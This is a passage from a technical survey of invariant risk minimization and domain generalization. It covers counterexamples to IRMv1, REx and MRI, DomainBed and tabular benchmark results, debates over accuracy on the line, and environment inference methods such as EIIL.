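in every environment. Only $b$ differs between environments, so the terms that contain it must balance separately: $2w_1w_2a = w_2$. Either $w_2$ is zero, as it should be, or $w_1 = 1/(2a) = 0.625$. In the second case the remaining terms give $w_2 = \pm 0.33$, and the equation then holds for every possible $b$. Even infinitely many environments would leave this solution in place. The scalar version prefers it to the invariant rule whenever colour is wrong less than about 28% of the time on average in training. As the penalty weight rises from zero, the IRMv1 solution moves steadily from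 the ERM rule towards it, so a stronger penalty makes the result worse.

The extra solutions exist only if shape is wrong in fewer than 14.6% of cases (or in more than 85.4%), which is why they did not appear in the original Coloured MNIST, where shape is wrong in 25% of cases. They do not change accuracy here, because all three learned rules predict the sign given by the shape bit. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on the corresponding images, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1 had lost its advantage, but it did not do worse than ERM, as the calculation suggests it would.

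### Choosing between invariant rules, and sampling noise

Even the full IRM objective can select a poor predictor from those that are truly invariant. Kamath and colleagues construct environments with two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each −1, 0 or 1. In every environment, the average label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ alone and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$ alone. Both rules are therefore invariant, but IRM can't combine them, because the label's relation to the two features together changes between environments. How often $X_2$ is zero also changes. If $X_2$ is rarely zero in training, the rule based on it has the lower loss and IRM selects it. In other environments $X_2$ is almost always zero, so the rule does hardly better than always predicting zero, even though the relation between $X_2$ and the label is the same. The rule based on $X_1$ has the same loss in every environment.

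Finite samples cause a different problem, since no relation is exactly equal in two samples. Kamath and colleagues take three environments with the original shape error of 25% and colour errors of 10%, 20% and 30%, for which both versions of IRM find the right rule. They then shift these error rates by at most half a percentage point, which is about the sampling error expected with 7,500 examples per environment. After the shift, the only solution of the exact scalar problem is to predict zero for everything. IRMv1 with a moderate penalty weight is barely affected, but at some larger weight its solution drops abruptly to zero. The weight therefore has to be large enough to enforce invariance but not so large that it enforces agreement in the noise. Presumably it could grow with the sample size, but nobody has a principled way to choose it.

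### Why a perfect fit removes the penalty

Large networks can often fit every training example, including the mislabelled ones. With squared error, the gradient in IRMv1 is the average of $2(\Phi(X) - Y)\Phi(X)$. If every prediction equals its label, every term is zero, and so is the penalty, whether the network relies on shapes, colours or memorised images.

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove a version for imperfect fits. If the training risks add up to at most $\delta$, then in every training environment

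$$\big|\nabla_w R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big|^2 \leq 2L_\Phi\,\delta$$

where $L_\Phi$ limits how fast the gradient can change with $w$. A risk cannot be negative, so a risk that is already close to zero has no room for a steep slope. Similar environments make the problem worse, because a spurious feature can then give a low risk in all of them. On Coloured MNIST, Yoshida and Slavakis found that the IRMv1 penalty was close to zero over the last 50 passes through the data, yet test accuracy was lower than for variants whose penalties remained larger.

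Some repairs limit what the network can memorise, either by pruning its connections or by replacing its single set of weights with a Bayesian distribution over weights. In Yoshida and Slavakis's experiments, the Bayesian version raised test accuracy on Coloured MNIST from 64.7% to 66.5%. Most other repairs change the penalty.

### Equal risks

Risk extrapolation (REx), which David Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, compares the risks of the environments instead of their gradients. As *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) explains, it extends worst-environment training by allowing negative weights:

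$$\min_f\ \max_{\sum_e \lambda_e = 1,\ \lambda_e \geq \lambda_{\min}}\ \sum_e \lambda_e R^e(f)$$

A negative $\lambda_{\min}$ lets the training environments stand in for more extreme ones. In Coloured MNIST, the colour-swap rates of the three environments satisfy 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%, so the test risk of any predictor is exactly eight times its first training risk minus seven times its second. In practice, Krueger and colleagues found it easier to optimise the sum of the risks plus a penalty on their variance:

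$$\min_f\ \sum_e R^e(f) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(f)\big)$$

Requiring exactly equal risks across environments solves the two-bit example. A rule that puts weights on the two bits has a risk independent of colour's reliability only if its colour weight is zero or its shape weight is 1.25. Among the rules that meet this condition, the invariant rule, with shape weight 0.80 and colour weight zero, has the lowest risk.

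REx also assumes that labels are equally hard to predict in every environment. In the three-variable regression, where the noise in $Y$ changed, the causal rule has risks of 10 and 20. The only linear rule with equal risks is $Y = X_2$, which relies entirely on the effect. REx therefore fails on the kind of problem IRM was designed to handle. It also fails in environments A and B of the Gaussian example, where $z_c + z_1 + z_2$ has the same risk in both. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend all their negative results, including the one with the balls, to penalties of this type.

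### The information bottleneck and the reciprocal condition

In 2021, Kartik Ahuja and colleagues added an information bottleneck to IRM. Among representations that satisfy the invariance condition and predict well, their method prefers the one that retains the least information about the input. This can remove a spurious feature that adds no predictive information beyond the stable features. The method therefore assumes that the stable features are sufficient for the prediction. They are not sufficient in the Gaussian example, where including $z_1 + z_2$ raises training accuracy from 84.1% to 95.8%.

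Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, reverse the condition instead. IRM fixes the average label for each output of the predictor, whereas their method, MRI, fixes the average output for each label:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X^e) \mid Y^e = y] = \mathbb{E}[f(X^{e'}) \mid Y^{e'} = y]$$

The practical version requires only that $\mathbb{E}[f(X^e)Y^e]$ be the same in every training environment. For the two-bit rule, this average is $w_1a + w_2b$. Since $b$ varies, the colour weight $w_2$ must be zero, which rules out the false solutions.

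For linear predictors, Huh and Baidya prove that MRI removes all $d_s$ spurious dimensions if there are more than $d_s$ training environments and they differ enough. The proof does not assume Gaussian features, but it requires as many environments as the result of Rosenfeld and colleagues. With only environments A and B, the product of the label and the output $z_c + z_1 + z_2$ averages 3 in both, so this output also passes the MRI test.

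MRI assumes that label frequencies and the distribution of the invariant features stay the same across environments. The causal rule in the three-variable regression violates this assumption, because the average of $X_1Y$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

The experiments included a new set of images in which the coarse pattern reliably predicted the label and the fine texture did not. MRI and IRMv1 were trained with the same optimiser, which adjusts how strongly the constraint is enforced during training. MRI reached 86% test accuracy, the same as a network trained without the spurious cue, and IRMv1 reached 77%. The information bottleneck version of IRM did significantly worse than MRI on this task. On coloured digits with a shape error of 10%, MRI and IRMv1 had similar accuracy, 90% and 91%, but as in the two-bit calculation, accuracy alone would have hidden a difference in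 test loss, which was 0.29 for MRI and 0.47 for IRMv1.

### Total variation and difficult examples

Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, interpret the IRMv1 penalty through total variation, a measure of how much a function changes over its whole domain. Engineers use it to remove noise from images. The IRMv1 penalty corresponds to a version that squares the changes, which tends to blur edges. A version based on absolute changes keeps edges sharp and favours functions that are constant in patches. Lai and Wang therefore replace the average squared gradient with the square of the average absolute gradient:

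$$\min_\Phi\ \mathbb{E}_w\big[R(w \circ \Phi)\big] + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_w\big[|\nabla_w R(w \circ \Phi)|\big]\big)^2$$

where the average over $w$ represents the average over environments. Gradients of 1 and 0 in two environments give a penalty of 0.5 under the old rule and 0.25 under the new one. Gradients of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25 under both.

Their analysis assumes that the environment affects the risk only through the classifier and not through the representation. To guarantee good predictions in new environments, it also requires a penalty weight that varies with the representation and a training set that includes every environment that can occur, at least once it is extended with mixtures. This assumes away much of the problem. In a test on house prices, where the training houses dated from 1900 to 1950 and the test houses were newer, the change reduced the mean squared error from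 0.817 to 0.442, almost the same as ERM's 0.441.

Both versions of the penalty are zero for exactly the same predictors, those whose gradient is zero in every environment. The new version may be easier to train, but it cannot exclude the false two-bit rule.

Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts*, add weights for difficult examples. A few cows on beaches may contradict the link between cows and grass, but in an environment's average loss they count for little. A second network therefore chooses weights within each environment that make the predictor's task harder, and the method uses the weighted risk $R_\theta^e$ both for prediction and for the penalty:

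$$\min_\Phi\ \max_{\theta,\,\lambda}\ \mathbb{E}_e\big[R_\theta^e\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_e\big[|\nabla_w R_\theta^e|\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

The KL term measures how far the weights are from uniform and stops them from concentrating on a few examples. If only the loss mattered, the best weight for an example with loss $\ell_i$ would be proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, an example with a loss of 3 would count about seven times as much as one with a loss of 1.

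This assumes that difficult examples are informative and not just mislabelled. When Wang and colleagues corrupted 10% of the training labels in a set of celebrity photographs, their method weighted the corrupted examples about in proportion to their number, while a simple rule that favoured examples with the highest losses gave them twice as much weight.

On simulated data with a reversed spurious feature and extra noise, the method averaged 68.4% accuracy on the worst test group over three runs, compared with 60.5% for a version that used the weights only for prediction. In five separate runs on the same type of data, its accuracy in the worst environment averaged 42%, with a standard deviation of 22 points. Its overall accuracy was higher than that of REx in all five runs, by an average of 2.3 points, so the method seems to help, but it is far from reliable on this problem.

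### Extrapolating the penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis apply the idea behind REx to the gradient penalty. The original penalty averages the gradient over an environment's examples and then squares it, so the penalty for a mixture of environments is not the mixture of their penalties. They square each example's gradient first:

$$J_e(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big|\nabla_{w|w=1}\,\ell(w \cdot \Phi(X^e),\,Y^e)\big|^2\Big]$$

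One version of their method then maximises a weighted sum of the $J_e$, again allowing some negative weights. The other adds up the $J_e$ and penalises their variance. Both assume that future environments differ from the training environments in the same ways that the training environments differ from each other, but more strongly.

They tested this on a regression with five causes and five effects of the label and two training environments. When the environments had noise scales of 0.2 and 1, the maximising version reduced the average squared error in the weights on the causes from 0.80 to 0.22. When the environments were more similar, with noise scales of 0.2 and 0.6, it reduced the error only from 1.42 to 1.01. A rule that ignored the causes completely would have an error of 1. Across four image collections, including Coloured MNIST, average accuracy was 68.2% for IRMv1, 69.3% for the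 variance version and 68.0% for the maximising version.

Squaring first means that noisy labels produce a penalty even for the right predictor. In the two-bit example with a shape error of 10%, $J_e$ is 0.23 in both training environments for the invariant rule, but 0.09 and 0.11 for the false rule that uses colour. The sum of these values would favour the false rule, so the result depends on how strongly the method penalises the difference between environments.

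### Failures that remain

The table shows whether each penalty is zero for three undesirable predictors, assuming squared error for the perfect fit.

| Penalty | Two-bit rule that uses colour | $z_c + z_1 + z_2$ in A and B | Perfect fit to training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | zero | zero | zero |
| REx (variance of risks) | positive | zero | zero |
| MRI | positive | zero | zero |
| Absolute total variation | zero | zero | zero |

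Tail reweighting and the extrapolated penalty also fail when the network fits the training data perfectly. If every example has zero loss and zero gradient, the result is zero for any choice of weights and any order of squaring. Computing the penalty on examples that the network has not trained on would reveal the memorisation, but would not supply missing environments.

The Gaussian example is harder to repair. The joint distribution of the label, $z_c$ and $z_1 + z_2$ is the same in environments A and B, so a learner cannot discover by comparing them that the sum is less reliable than $z_c$. It needs either another environment or prior knowledge of which features are likely to change.

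## Benchmark tests against ordinary training

Counterexamples show that invariance methods can fail, but not how these methods usually compare with ordinary training on real data. The comparisons published by 2020 could not settle this because each used its own datasets, networks and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both helped to invent IRM, introduced a shared testbed called DomainBed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). It runs every method under the same conditions.

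### DomainBed

The full version, published in 2021, covers fourteen methods and seven image datasets. Three of the datasets are Coloured MNIST, PACS and VLCS. The other four are Rotated MNIST, which turns the digits by different angles; Office-Home and DomainNet, which show everyday objects in several styles; and Terra Incognita, which consists of camera-trap images collected by Beery and colleagues. The methods include ERM, IRM, REx and worst-environment training. Several others match feature distributions between environments. CORAL, for example, matches the means and covariances of the features. Mixup trains on blends of images from different environments.

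The procedure is the same for every method:

1. Hide one environment and train on the others.
2. Train 20 networks with randomly drawn settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight.
3. Choose one of the 20 by a fixed rule and measure its accuracy in the hidden environment.
4. Do this for each environment in turn, then repeat the whole study twice with new random choices.

This required training 58,000 networks. Except for those used on the digits, the networks were versions of ResNet-50, a larger network in the same family as ResNet-18, and had been pretrained on the ImageNet photographs.

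The table shows average accuracy in per cent over the seven datasets, for three rules of choosing among the 20 networks.

| Method | Accuracy on held-out training data | Leave one environment out | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| REx | 65.6 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| Worst-environment training | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
| Mixup | 66.7 | 63.8 | 69.0 |
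| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beats ERM by more than one point, although in their own table CORAL beats it by 1.8 points under the second rule. They found no statistically significant improvement over ERM. Carefully tuned ERM also outperformed the best previously published results, averaging 81.9% against 81.6% on four of the datasets.

IRM's average is 1.2 points lower than ERM's under the first rule, mostly because of DomainNet, where IRM scored 33.9% and ERM 40.9%. On the other six datasets, their averages differ by about a quarter of a point.

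The near-ties arise partly because many of the methods turn into ERM when their penalty weight is zero, so tuning can select ordinary training if nothing works better. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. Replacing ResNet-50 with ResNet-18 lowered ERM's score by 3.7 points. With ResNet-50, ERM scored 85.5% on PACS, slightly more than StableNet's earlier 84.7% with ResNet-18, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

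### Choosing a model without test data

Every method has settings, which researchers in ordinary machine learning choose by holding back some training data and picking the settings that do best on that data. After a distribution shift, the held-back data no longer resembles the data the model is used on, and no labelled examples from the new environment are available. Any rule for choosing settings therefore relies on an assumption about how the new environment relates to the old ones, just as the training method does.

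The first rule in the table assumes that the training and test environments are similar. The second leaves out each training environment in turn, trains on the others and tests on the one left out. It then retrains with the settings that had the best average score. This rule assumes that training and test environments are drawn from one larger population. The third, called oracle selection, uses labelled test data, as the original Coloured MNIST experiment did. DomainBed allows only one check against this data per network, at the end of training.

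| Dataset and method | Accuracy on held-out training data | Leave one environment out | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, ERM | 51.5 | 36.7 | 57.8 |
| Coloured MNIST, IRM | 52.0 | 40.3 | 67.7 |
| Terra Incognita, ERM | 46.1 | 41.4 | 53.0 |
| Terra Incognita, IRM | 47.6 | 41.2 | 50.5 |

On Coloured MNIST, IRM has a large advantage only under oracle selection. When the reversed environment is hidden, networks that use colour have the highest accuracy on held-out training data, so the first rule excludes the settings under which the penalty works. The second rule holds out one of the two remaining environments, so each trial network trains on a single environment and IRM has nothing to compare it with.

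The Coloured MNIST figures are averages over three tests, only one of which is the original task. In the other two, the training data include the environment with reversed colours. Colour then matches the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled examples, so ERM should learn shape and score up to 75%. A network that scored 75% on both of these tests, but followed colour on the original task and scored 10%, would average 53%, close to ERM's 51.5%. The average therefore hides most of ERM's failure on the original task.

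On Terra Incognita, the choice of selection rule changed ERM's accuracy by almost twelve points, far more than the gap between ERM and IRM under any one rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend treating a method without a selection rule as incomplete and labelling any result that relied on test data.

### Camera traps and other natural shifts

*Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* (2024) lists accuracy on Terra Incognita for each camera location. The averages match DomainBed's figures for oracle selection.

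| Hidden location | ERM | IRM | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.4 | 56.5 | 67.6 |
| 38 | 49.3 | 49.8 | 51.0 |
| 43 | 60.1 | 57.1 | 59.0 |
| 46 | 43.2 | 38.6 | 40.0 |
| Average | 53.0 | 50.5 | 54.4 |

ERM's accuracy varied by 17 points across locations. Mixup's lead in the average comes mostly from location 100, and Mixup did worse than ERM at two of the four locations. The same paper's run of ERM averaged 48.6%, which is 4.4 points below the earlier figure. That gap is larger than the one between ERM and either of the other methods, although the two runs may have used different settings.

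WILDS, a benchmark released in 2021, collects shifts that arise in practice, such as those between wildlife cameras, hospitals, or satellite images from different years. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) compared methods on four of its datasets, mostly with figures from the public leaderboard. Most existing methods did about as well as ERM, as in DomainBed. The paper's own method improved on ERM on almost all the datasets. Leaderboard entries come from different teams, so this comparison is less controlled than DomainBed's.

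### Large-scale pretraining

Models such as CLIP learn from hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web, compared with about a million labelled photographs in ImageNet. Using these models has raised benchmark scores far more than any change of training method did in DomainBed. HyperAI's *Domain Generalization On Domainnet*, a leaderboard compiled from published papers, lists a method built on a large version of CLIP at 65.5% and several others above 62%. DomainBed's ERM scored 40.9% on the same dataset, with a smaller network.

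These scores are hard to interpret as evidence of generalisation. DomainNet tests whether a model that has learned from some styles can recognise objects in another, such as sketches, but the web is full of labelled sketches. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) warns that web-scale training sets cover so many styles that they may already contain the test environments. This may not matter to someone who only needs to classify sketches, but a high score gives little reason to expect good results in an environment that the web does not cover, such as images from a new type of medical scanner.

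Pretraining also does not remove shortcuts altogether. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, from the Llama and Qwen families, on examples in which a spurious cue was misleading. Training on a wider variety of cues raised accuracy on cues that were not in the training set, so the models had learned something general about misleading cues. But it also lowered accuracy on ordinary images. Part of that drop may come from a new shortcut, such as avoiding the obvious answer.

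### Causal features in tabular data

Nobody can list the causal features in image benchmarks, so when IRM fails on one, it may only have failed to find those features. Tabular data about people has named columns, so researchers can pick the causes by hand. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) does this for 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

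They consulted published research and a medical practitioner, and sorted the features of each task into overlapping groups:

- **Causal:** the feature almost certainly affects the label, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue.
- **Arguably causal:** all the causal features, plus those that may also be affected by the label or whose influence is plausible but uncertain.
- **Anti-causal:** the label almost certainly affects the feature, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue.

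One task is to predict whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, using racial groups as the environments. The causal features are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal, since diabetes raises the risk of both.

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
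|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| College Scorecard (education) | 118 | 34 | 11 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

For each group of features, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of models, including neural networks and ensembles of decision trees. They tuned every method over 50 trials and selected models by their accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. The main results come from 42,000 models.

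In all 16 tasks, the models using all features were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both the training environments and the new one. Models using the arguably causal features came second, and models using only the causal features came last. The causal models also lost no less accuracy in the new environment, and in seven tasks they lost significantly more than the models using all features. The one apparent exception was predicting death in hospital, where the causal models kept their accuracy by predicting the more common outcome for everyone.

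In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment, though the anti-causal features did extremely badly on their own in two of these tasks. In the eight tasks with enough training environments for IRM, REx and similar methods, none of these methods improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned any causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it, which fits its tendency to return an empty set.

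They also checked whether a few misclassified features could explain the result, by removing causal features one at a time and by trying 500 random subsets of features per task. Subsets clearly beat the full set only in ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. All of these subsets lacked the same feature, the skill that the question tests. This feature is clearly a cause of the answer, so the improvement from removing it doesn't support causal predictors.

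The comparison is unfair to the causal models because five features out of 7,491 carry little information, and in seven of the 16 tasks these models mostly predicted the majority label. The arguably causal features are a fairer test. They never beat the full set, though their loss of accuracy after the shift was indistinguishable from that of the full set in 15 tasks.

### Replies to the tabular study

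Nastl and Hardt argue that typical tabular data do not meet the assumptions of the theory behind causal predictors, and that advocates of causal methods should produce real datasets on which those methods perform better. They do not dispute the theory itself.

The first reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025), examined which features shifted in income, public health coverage and voting, the three tasks in which the causal models were furthest behind. Many of the features classed as causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, had the largest changes in their relation to the label. For many of the other features, that relation barely changed. Either the classification was wrong or hidden variables affected both the features and the label. In both cases, a model that used all the features had access to more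 stable information.

They also ran a simulation in which the label is

$$y = ax + s\,b^\top r + \text{noise}$$

where $x$ is the causal feature and $r$ contains the others. In training, $s = 1$. If $s$ stays at 1 in the test, the model with all features wins, and if $s$ becomes −1, the model with only $x$ wins. One can also calculate where the advantage changes hands. If $x$ and $r$ are independent and have mean zero, the full model's excess error is proportional to $(1-s)^2$ and the causal model's to $s^2$, so the causal model wins only when $s$ falls below one half. The other features must lose more than half their effect before it pays to ignore them. As written, though, $r$ helps to generate $y$, so it is a cause of $y$ in the usual sense. The simulation therefore shows the danger of unstable features, whether or not they are causal.

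*When Shift Happens* (2026) also attributes the success of ERM and of models with all features to such hidden variables. The extra features may serve as stand-ins for them. For example, if income depends on local wages but the dataset does not record them, the length of a person's commute may reveal something about those wages, even though it does not cause income.

Both replies accept the practical result and explain it by saying that the recorded causes were not stable and the other features mostly were. An analyst with a similar dataset therefore has little reason to discard features merely because they are not causes. A better guide is whether a feature's relation to the label has been stable.

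### When a test penalises spurious features

In many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in the test environment. Researchers call this pattern accuracy on the line, because plotting the two accuracies against each other on a suitable scale gives points close to a rising line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that such benchmarks contain no shift that would reveal the harm spurious features do, so the pattern does not show that the harm is small.

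One paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. In essence, the shift must change the spurious relation so much that using it lowers accuracy. When the conditions hold, the strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, known as "accuracy on the line", disappears.

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of three models on Coloured MNIST, in test environments where colour mismatches the label at different rates. The training column pools the two original training environments.

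| Model | Training | Colour wrong 20% | Colour wrong 25% | Colour wrong 50% | Colour wrong 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows shape | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Follows each half the time | 80 | 77.5 | 75 | 62.5 | 42.5 |
| Follows colour | 85 | 80 | 75 | 50 | 10 |

When colour is wrong in 20% of test cases, it is less reliable than in training, but the model that relies on it still has higher test accuracy. Test accuracy rises with training accuracy, so a benchmark with this shift would favour models that use the shortcut. The ranking reverses only when colour is wrong in more than 25% of test cases.

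Salaudeen and colleagues audited the leading benchmark datasets and found that most show accuracy on the line, so by this standard they cannot measure the benefit of removing spurious features. They recommend building new benchmarks around natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the relations between variables.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had noticed the same weakness in 2020. In every DomainBed dataset except Coloured MNIST, they wrote, the environment changes the images but probably not the relation between image and label. *Spawrious* (2023) makes a similar point about the satellite images in WILDS. The test images date from several years after the training images, but nothing reverses the spurious correlations a model could have learned.

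This is a good objection to using DomainBed as evidence that invariance methods don't work, but a weaker defence of those methods. If natural shifts are rarely large enough for relying on the shortcut to hurt accuracy, the existing benchmarks are representative and ERM is the sensible default. The objection also risks circularity, because a benchmark that counts as valid only when ERM does badly on it cannot show that ERM does well. Evidence that the relation changed has to come from something other than the models' ranking, such as a known change in how a hospital records its data.

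An average over the whole test set can also hide the harm. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the test sets of common benchmarks for groups of examples on which models with higher training accuracy did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. In one case, chest X-ray models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity (MIT EECS, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*).

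Such a search can also find groups that have nothing to do with spurious features. Good models match wrong labels less often than bad models do, so a group of mislabelled images would show the same pattern. The patient groups are better evidence because they have a medical meaning. Label noise also complicates the original criterion. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features can be enough to break accuracy on the line.

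Results on one shifted test set may also be poor predictors of results on others. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compared language models' results on several shifted test sets after controlling for accuracy on familiar data. Results on the same two test sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another.

### Tests in which the shortcut fails

If the benchmarks are the problem, specialised methods should beat ERM when the spurious relation reverses, and sometimes they do. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to medical data and reversed them in the test environment. The specialised methods clearly beat ERM only when the correlation was so strong that ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance. Even then, they performed far worse than a model trained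 on data without the artificial correlation.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports a small advantage for IRM on a version of Coloured MNIST with less label noise. With 500 training examples, IRM reached 72% test accuracy and ERM 69%, while a network trained on greyscale images reached 82%. With 2,000 examples, the figures were 91%, 90% and 93%. Each gap between IRM and ERM is about as large as the variation between runs. The paper suggests that invariance methods do best when the spurious signal is simple and shifts strongly, as colour does here, and less well on the subtle, high-dimensional shifts in DomainBed.

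Much larger gains are possible when a method can also train on images from the test environment, which DomainBed's methods never see. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) used a few such images, without labels, and beat ERM by 38.9 points on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading land or water backgrounds, and by 6.6 points on Coloured MNIST. Most of the other methods in that comparison did little better than ERM, and some did worse.

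### More varied training environments

Zheng and Teng (2026) offer another explanation for ERM's strength in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*. They argue that ERM itself approaches the invariant predictor when the training environments differ enough from one another.

Their main theorem concerns $E$ training environments, no two of which differ by more than $\alpha$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It puts a limit on the share of environments in which the learned predictor is far from the correct one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this share is at most

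$$1 - \frac{\alpha + \log 2}{\log(E-1)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2E}}$$

The limit falls as the permitted difference between environments grows, up to a maximum that depends on the number of environments. With 101 environments and $\delta$ at 5%, the limit is 75% for $\alpha = 1$ and 32% for $\alpha = 3$.

There are strong reasons to doubt this result. Because $\alpha$ is only an upper bound, environments that hardly differ also satisfy the condition for a large $\alpha$, and the theorem would imply the same low error for them. The theorem also covers any estimator, which would include one that ignores its training data. The argument builds on Fano's lemma, which gives a lower bound on the error. A bigger shift reduces that bound, which makes a small error possible but doesn't guarantee it.

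Zheng and Teng trained on two pairs of Coloured MNIST environments and tested on the usual test environment, which has a colour-swap rate of 90%. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Swap rates in training | ERM | IRM | ERM on greyscale images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 28.3 | 15.2 | 64.5 |
| 10% and 50% | 49.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |

ERM also depended less on colour with the more varied pair. Swapping the colours of images from the 10% environment changed its accuracy there by 33 points, compared with 55 points for the less varied pair.

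ERM did better because colour became less accurate than shape. Colour was right for 85% of the images in the first pooled dataset but only 70% in the second, compared with 75% for shape. The difference between the training environments cannot be what helped, because an equal mixture of images with swap rates of 10% and 50% has the same distribution as a single environment with a swap rate of 30%. ERM would learn the same thing from that single environment, where there is no shift.

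The same applies to their simulated regression, where one feature is an effect of the label plus noise. They compared three environments, with noise variances from 1 to 3, against thirty, with variances from 1 to 30. In theory, ERM's weight on this feature falls from 0.33 with three environments to 0.06 with thirty. A single environment with the thirty environments' average variance of 15.5 would also give 0.06, because that much noise makes the feature a poor predictor.

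Including a training environment in which the shortcut fails is useful. In the Coloured MNIST experiment, it raised test accuracy by 21 points for ERM and 42 points for IRM. IRM scored 8 points higher than ERM with the more varied pair of training environments, but 13 points lower with the other pair.

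## Finding environments in data that lack environment labels

Most datasets lack the environment labels that IRM needs. Stable learning works without them, but it cannot discard a feature like the colour in Coloured MNIST. Environment inference divides the pooled data into artificial environments between which the spurious feature's relationship to the label differs as much as possible, then trains a model for invariance across them.

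### Splitting the data by a model's mistakes

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed a three-step method called EIIL:

1. Train a reference model on the pooled data by ERM.
2. Keep this model fixed and search for the two environments across which it is furthest from invariant. Each example has an adjustable probability of belonging to the first environment, and the search changes these probabilities to make the IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
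3. Train a new model for invariance across the two environments.

Suppose the reference model for Coloured MNIST has learned only colour. In the pooled data, colour matches the label in 85% of examples, so the model gives each red digit an 85% probability of label 1. The worst-case split for this model puts the examples whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. The table compares this split with the original environments. The last column is the gradient in IRMv1 with cross-entropy loss, which is positive where the model is too confident.

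| Environment | Colour matches label | Shape matches label | Gradient of colour model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, first | 80% | 75% | +0.09 |
| Original, second | 90% | 75% | −0.09 |
| Inferred, first | 100% | 75% | −0.26 |
| Inferred, second | 0% | 75% | +1.47 |

Shape is equally reliable in both inferred environments, because the random colour swaps don't depend on shape. Colour predicts the label perfectly in one environment and is always wrong in the other, a much larger difference than in the original environments, where it is right 80% and 90% of the time. EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy without environment labels, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments and 13.8% for ERM. The gap between EIIL and IRM is about as large as the variation between runs.

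For large datasets, Creager and colleagues use a faster search that groups examples with similar predictions and separates each group by label. Several splits can satisfy this rule equally well, including one that puts every example with label 1 in the same environment. With that split, no useful feature has the same relation to the label in both environments. In Coloured MNIST, the gradient search avoids this split because the colour model's gradient would be zero in both environments.

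EIIL depends on the reference model having learned the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues tested this by changing the proportion of flipped labels in Coloured MNIST. With more than 20% flipped, EIIL did at least as well as IRM. With fewer than 10% flipped, shape predicted the label better than colour did, so ERM learned shape and EIIL failed. In that case, EIIL's search separates examples by whether their shape matches the label, which makes shape look completely unreliable and colour look stable. EIIL worked well at every noise level when the reference model was hand-coded to use only colour.

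In most real problems the reference model learns a mixture of features. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how well its mistakes then identify the minority examples, those in which the spurious feature contradicts the label. If the feature matches the label in a fraction $\rho$ of examples, and the model departs from the feature in a fraction $\epsilon$ of both majority and minority examples, the minority's share of the mistakes is

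$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho = 0.95$, as in Waterbirds, the share is 72% for $\epsilon = 0.02$ but only 32% for $\epsilon = 0.1$.

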